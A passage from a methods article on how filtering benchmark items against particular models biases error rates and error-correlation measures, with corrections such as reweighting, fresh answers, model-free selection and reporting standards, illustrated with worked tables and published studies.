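Phang and colleagues suggest a third possibility, which they did not test. Builders could filter with a diverse group of models, or weight each item according to which of those models would have kept it. This might spread the penalty so that no model's score is lowered much.

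The rule for keeping an item affects how far the penalty spreads. In the next table, five filtering models and one outside model each miss 20% of the pool, and their errors are independent. The error rates come from the same recorded answers that the builders used for filtering.

| Items kept | Share of pool kept | Error rate of a filtering model | Error rate of the outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
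| One chosen model fails | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| At least one of five fails | 67% | 30% | 20% |
| At least two of five fail | 26% | 45% | 20% |
| All five fail | 0.03% | 100% | 20% |

The lenient rule cuts the gap between a filtering model and the outside model from 80 points to 10, but it keeps two-thirds of the pool and so hardly works as a filter. The strictest rule restores the full 80-point gap. Because the errors in this example are independent, no rule makes the test harder for the outside model. Real models' errors are partly correlated, so filtering would also raise the outside model's error rate, and the gap would be smaller.

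The panel also has to contain models that actually differ. The filter for MMLU-Pro used eight models, but four came from the Llama-2 family, and their failures alone were enough to keep an item. Even a varied panel puts its members at some disadvantage to models outside it, and selecting items by the number of members that fail lowers the error correlations within the panel. Running more models also costs more, as Phang and colleagues note.

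### Asking again after filtering

Whatever the filter, its builders can discard the answers they used for selection and score new ones, which removes the part of a model's failure that was bad luck. The same principle applies to leaderboards, where the top model is usually there partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a test of this effect in which researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring the selected models on the other. The second score is unbiased because it played no part in the selection.

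Because a filter selects items, correcting its selection bias requires fresh answers to the same items, whereas fresh tasks are enough to correct the bias from a leaderboard, which selects models. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, researchers have to reword the question or reorder the options, and the changed item tests something slightly different.

Splitting the pool helps when a builder wants to target a kind of item. Suppose model A does badly on negation in one half of the pool. The builder can then take every negation item from the other half, including those A would pass. A's score on these items is a fair estimate of how well it handles negation, but a test made up of them still overrepresents a topic on which A is weak.

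Fresh answers do not remove blind spots, so the filtered set still contains more of A's than the pool does.

### Keeping a sample of the items that the model passed

The earlier designs all change which items a filter selects or how researchers score them. Reweighting, a standard technique in survey sampling, instead lets researchers estimate what the results would have been on the whole pool. It requires the test's builders to keep a random sample of the items they would otherwise throw away.

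In the 1,000-item pool used earlier, A and B each miss 200 items, including 100 that both miss. Suppose the builders keep all 200 items that A missed, draw 80 at random from the 800 that A passed, and record how they sampled. Each of the 80 represents ten passed items, so it gets a weight of ten, while each item that A missed gets a weight of one. The table applies this design to the pool.

| | In the pool | In the test | Weight | Weighted total |
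|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Only A fails | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Only B fails | 100 | 10 on average | 10 | 100 |
| Neither fails | 700 | 70 on average | 10 | 700 |

The weighted totals match the pool on average, as do the measures calculated from them: a joint failure rate of 10%, an error rate of 20% for B and an error correlation of 0.375. Without weights, the same 280 items would give a joint failure rate of 36% and an error correlation of 0.35.

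Keeping all of A's failures gives a more precise estimate of the errors B shares with A than a plain random sample of 280 items would, but a less precise estimate of B's other errors. Another draw of 80 might contain 7 or 13 items that only B misses instead of 10, and the weights multiply the difference by ten. B's estimated error rate therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the plain random sample. A change of one standard error in either direction moves the estimated correlation to about 0.32 or 0.44. The joint failure rate is exact for this pool, because every joint failure is among the 200 items that the builders kept. A plain random sample would estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.5 points.

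If the builders keep none of the items that A passes, weighting cannot correct the bias, because there are no such items to give extra weight to. B misses half of the 200 items that A fails, but very different pools could produce that same result.

| B's errors on the 800 items that A passed | B's error rate in the pool | Error correlation in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.375 |
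| 400 | 50% | 0 |
| 800 | 90% | −0.67 |

A researcher with only the filtered set cannot tell these pools apart. Running B on a few dozen discarded items would rule out most of them.

Reweighting also works with fresh answers and lets A stay in the comparison. Fresh answers don't change the weights, which depend only on how likely each item was to enter the test. Builders can still publish the 200 hard items as the main test and the 80 easier ones as a supplement for estimating results on the pool. But reviewers have to check both groups to the same standard. If they discard a quarter of the failed items as faulty and never examine the passed ones, the weights will no longer match the pool.

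### Choosing items without consulting a model

Test builders can avoid the filtering model's influence altogether by choosing items without using models' answers. They can list the topics the test should cover and draw a fixed number of items from each. They can also choose items that people find difficult, as ChaosNLI did for two of its three parts by selecting items on which annotators disagreed. However, the items may be too easy to separate the best models, and those on which people disagree are often ambiguous.

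Selecting test items without a model can still favour some answers over others. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim*, which tested how well 24 language models forecast events in simulated worlds. In one simulation, computer players competed in FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. The researchers paused each of eight games at turn 60 and continued it 1,000 times with different random numbers. If one civilisation captured another's city in 300 of the continuations, the true probability of that event was 30%. The researchers could therefore choose questions by their true probability before any model had made a forecast.

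The games yielded 23,241 candidate questions, most with probabilities near 0% or 100%. To spread the main set of 750 evenly between 5% and 95%, the researchers divided that range into five equal bands and drew 30 questions from each band at each of five forecasting distances. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between it and the true probability, so lower scores are better.

Selecting questions so that their probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% favors a forecaster who always says 50%. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the average probability among the candidates is 20%, so the best single forecast for them is 20%. On the evenly spread questions, always forecasting 20% gives an expected score of 0.173, while always forecasting 50% gives 0.083. Lower scores are better, so the selection makes the better-informed forecaster look worse. In the real test, a constant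 50% scored 0.075 and beat all 24 models.

Lee and colleagues checked how much this mattered by weighting each question. For each weight, they divided the number of candidate questions with the same band, forecasting distance and question type by the number selected from that group, then rescaled the weights to keep the mix of question types the same.

| | Equal weights | Selection weights |
|---|---|---|
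| Average score of the models | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Score of a constant 50% forecast | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| Correlation between general capability and how well forecasts track the true probabilities | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two versions, and the constant forecast still beat every model. The last row changed far more. Selection may therefore change a correlation substantially while having little effect on averages and rankings, so measures of shared error are worth checking separately even when the accuracy ranking looks stable.

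Lee and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the weights. They had put the rarest events (up to 5%) into a separate set of 300 questions and the near-certain ones into a set of 50. Weighting within the main set cannot bring back the questions this division excluded, so each set's scores apply only to events in its own range. If the sets are combined, the result depends on their relative weight. Asking questions in groups instead of one at a time slightly improved the average score over all 1,100 questions, from 0.138 to 0.135, but worsened it from 0.186 to 0.207 when every probability band had the same total weight.

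### Separating model failures from bad items

The designs above address which failures a test contains, but they don't establish whether a failure comes from the model's error or a faulty item. Checking every answer key takes a great deal of expert time, so two projects use outside evidence to narrow down which items to check.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use human answers. Their measure, AdvScore, is highest for items that skilled people answer correctly and skilled models do not. It rests on item response theory, the method that Land used to find faulty answer keys. In the version that Sung and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

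1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the item, and γ is its discriminability, or how sharply the probability rises with skill. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has an even chance. An ambiguous question, such as one asking for "a capital of Georgia" when both Atlanta and Tbilisi would do, gets a γ near zero because skill hardly helps.

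For each item, the measure compares people of above-average skill with models of above-average skill:

AdvScore = (P(people) − P(models)) / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here δ is the disagreement among human experts, which lowers the score of doubtful items, and κ is a bonus between 0 and 1 that grows with γ. Suppose that skilled people have a β of 1, skilled models a β of 0, and an item a θ of 0.5 and a γ of 2. The people then have a 73% chance of answering correctly and the models 27%. With a δ of 0.1 and a κ of 0.86, the item scores 0.78. If its θ were 4, both groups would almost always fail and the score would be close to zero. This helps screen out items with a wrong answer key, which often look like items that nobody can answer.

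Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of questions, with ten models from 2020 to 2024. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and the older TrickMe scored 0.13. The other two, FM2 and Bamboogle, had negative scores (−0.07 and −0.21), which means skilled models did better on them than skilled people. Both had scored negative since the 2022 models, although their builders had designed them to be hard for machines. AdvQA's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the team gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. The writers also saw live output from several systems as they worked, including DPR, a retrieval system that is among the ten models compared.

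AdvScore is a promising but coarse way to find sound items that are hard for models. It represents each participant's skill as a single value on a shared scale. The formula then predicts that whichever group is higher on that scale, skilled people or skilled models, will do better on every item with a positive γ. It therefore cannot pick out the few items that people find easier in a set where models are generally better. For the same reason, it predicts identical results for two models of equal skill, even if they fail on completely different items, so it cannot measure shared error. Choosing items by AdvScore is also a form of filtering if the models that supplied the answers are later compared on those items. AdvScore also needs answers from many people, including experts, which Sung and colleagues acknowledge is hard to arrange.

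Where people cannot supply the answers, other evidence may be enough. *EvoBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict the daily flow of rivers. These are not language models, but the same problem arises. Each new round of the benchmark gives more weight to the kinds of river basin that the models predicted badly in the last one. Weighting by error alone would fill the benchmark with basins that have broken gauges, so a kind of basin has to pass three checks before it gets the extra weight.

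1. At least two independent machine-learning models must do badly on it, so that the failure is not a quirk of one model.
2. A conventional hydrological model must predict it acceptably, which shows that the data contain enough information. If every model fails, the data are the more likely cause.
3. The measurements must be physically possible. Over many years, a river cannot carry away more water than falls on its basin as rain and snow.

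A language-model agent evaluates the evidence for the second check and resolves ambiguous cases in the third. For example, a long stretch of constant flow may come from a stuck sensor or from a dam releasing water at a steady rate.

The second check worked well for low flows in dry basins. One of the strongest machine-learning models did worse there than a simple hydrological model called HBV, so the information was available and the machine-learning model had failed to use it. For floods, the result depended heavily on which reference model was used. The machine-learning models underestimated peak flows by roughly 30% to 40%. HBV was off by about as much, which would suggest a problem with the data, but the US government's National Water Model was off by only 13%, which suggests a problem with the models.

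The first check makes shared error harder to measure because it admits only failures shared by at least two models. If a study compared just two models, every admitted case would be a joint failure. Sun and colleagues publish unweighted scores beside the weighted ones, so readers can see the results without the extra emphasis. Each of their rounds covers five years and starts one year after the previous round, so four-fifths of the data in a new round also helped to select the cases it emphasises.

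A test for language models could adopt the second and third checks. Its builders could confirm that a person or a program reaches the keyed answer without help from the compared models, and they could check the key against a rule that involves no model, such as whether a physics answer has the right units.

### Simulating a filter

Researchers can test directly, and with few resources, how much a filter distorts measures of shared error between current models. They need a test whose items were not filtered against any model and a published record of how each model answered each item. They can then apply a filter themselves and see how the measures change.

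1. Calculate joint failure rates, error correlation, error consistency, CAPA and agreement when both wrong for every pair of models on the full set.
2. Choose one model as the filter and delete every item that it answered correctly.
3. Recalculate every measure for every pair on the items that are left.
4. Repeat with each of the other models as the filter.
5. Compare the results for three groups: pairs that include the filter, pairs that include one of its relatives, and pairs unrelated to it.

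Phang and colleagues used 18 models to filter four previously unfiltered datasets, then recalculated accuracy and rankings, but not measures of shared error. MMLU would suit a test that adds those measures. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on its 14,042 questions, giving 2,485 pairs. Any one model used as the filter would belong to 70 of those pairs, leaving 2,415 that do not include it. If that model were 80% accurate, filtering would leave the roughly 2,800 questions it got wrong, enough for fairly precise estimates. The test would need no new answers from the models.

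Two control sets would make the results easier to interpret. A random subset with as many items as the filtered set shows how much the measures vary by chance. A second subset, matched to the filtered set in difficulty for models unrelated to the filter or the pair, shows how much of the change comes from difficulty alone. The rest of the change is due to the filtering model's particular weaknesses. Researchers could also put back a random tenth of the deleted items, give each a weight of ten, and check that the measures return to their full-set values.

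The results would show whether an outside filter usually raises or lowers error correlation among real models, which the simple calculation with easy and hard items cannot determine. They might not hold for other tests, because the newest models answer most of MMLU correctly and a filter may behave differently on questions that require a written answer. Most published records contain only one answer per item, so they cannot show whether a model would answer the same way again.

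### What a study should report about its filter

Most of these corrections require information that only the test's builders have. Publishing it takes them little effort, and a study that compares models on filtered items should include at least the following.

- The name and version of every filtering model, its settings, and how many attempts it had at each item. If people wrote the items, the report should also state whether they could see a model's replies.
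- The exact rule for keeping an item, the size of the candidate pool, and the number of items removed at each stage and in each topic, with human review counted separately.
- Which compared models were also filters, or have the same base model or developer as one.
- Whether the scores come from the answers used for filtering or from new ones.
- Each pair's results separately for every filter, where there was more than one.
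- The chance that each item had of entering the test, and results with and without the corresponding weights.

The most valuable addition is a record of which discarded items each model answered correctly. Builders who don't want to publish the discarded questions, for instance because they plan to use them in a later test, can still release a table showing, by item number, whether each model answered correctly. This is enough to calculate error rates, joint failure rates and error correlations for the whole pool.
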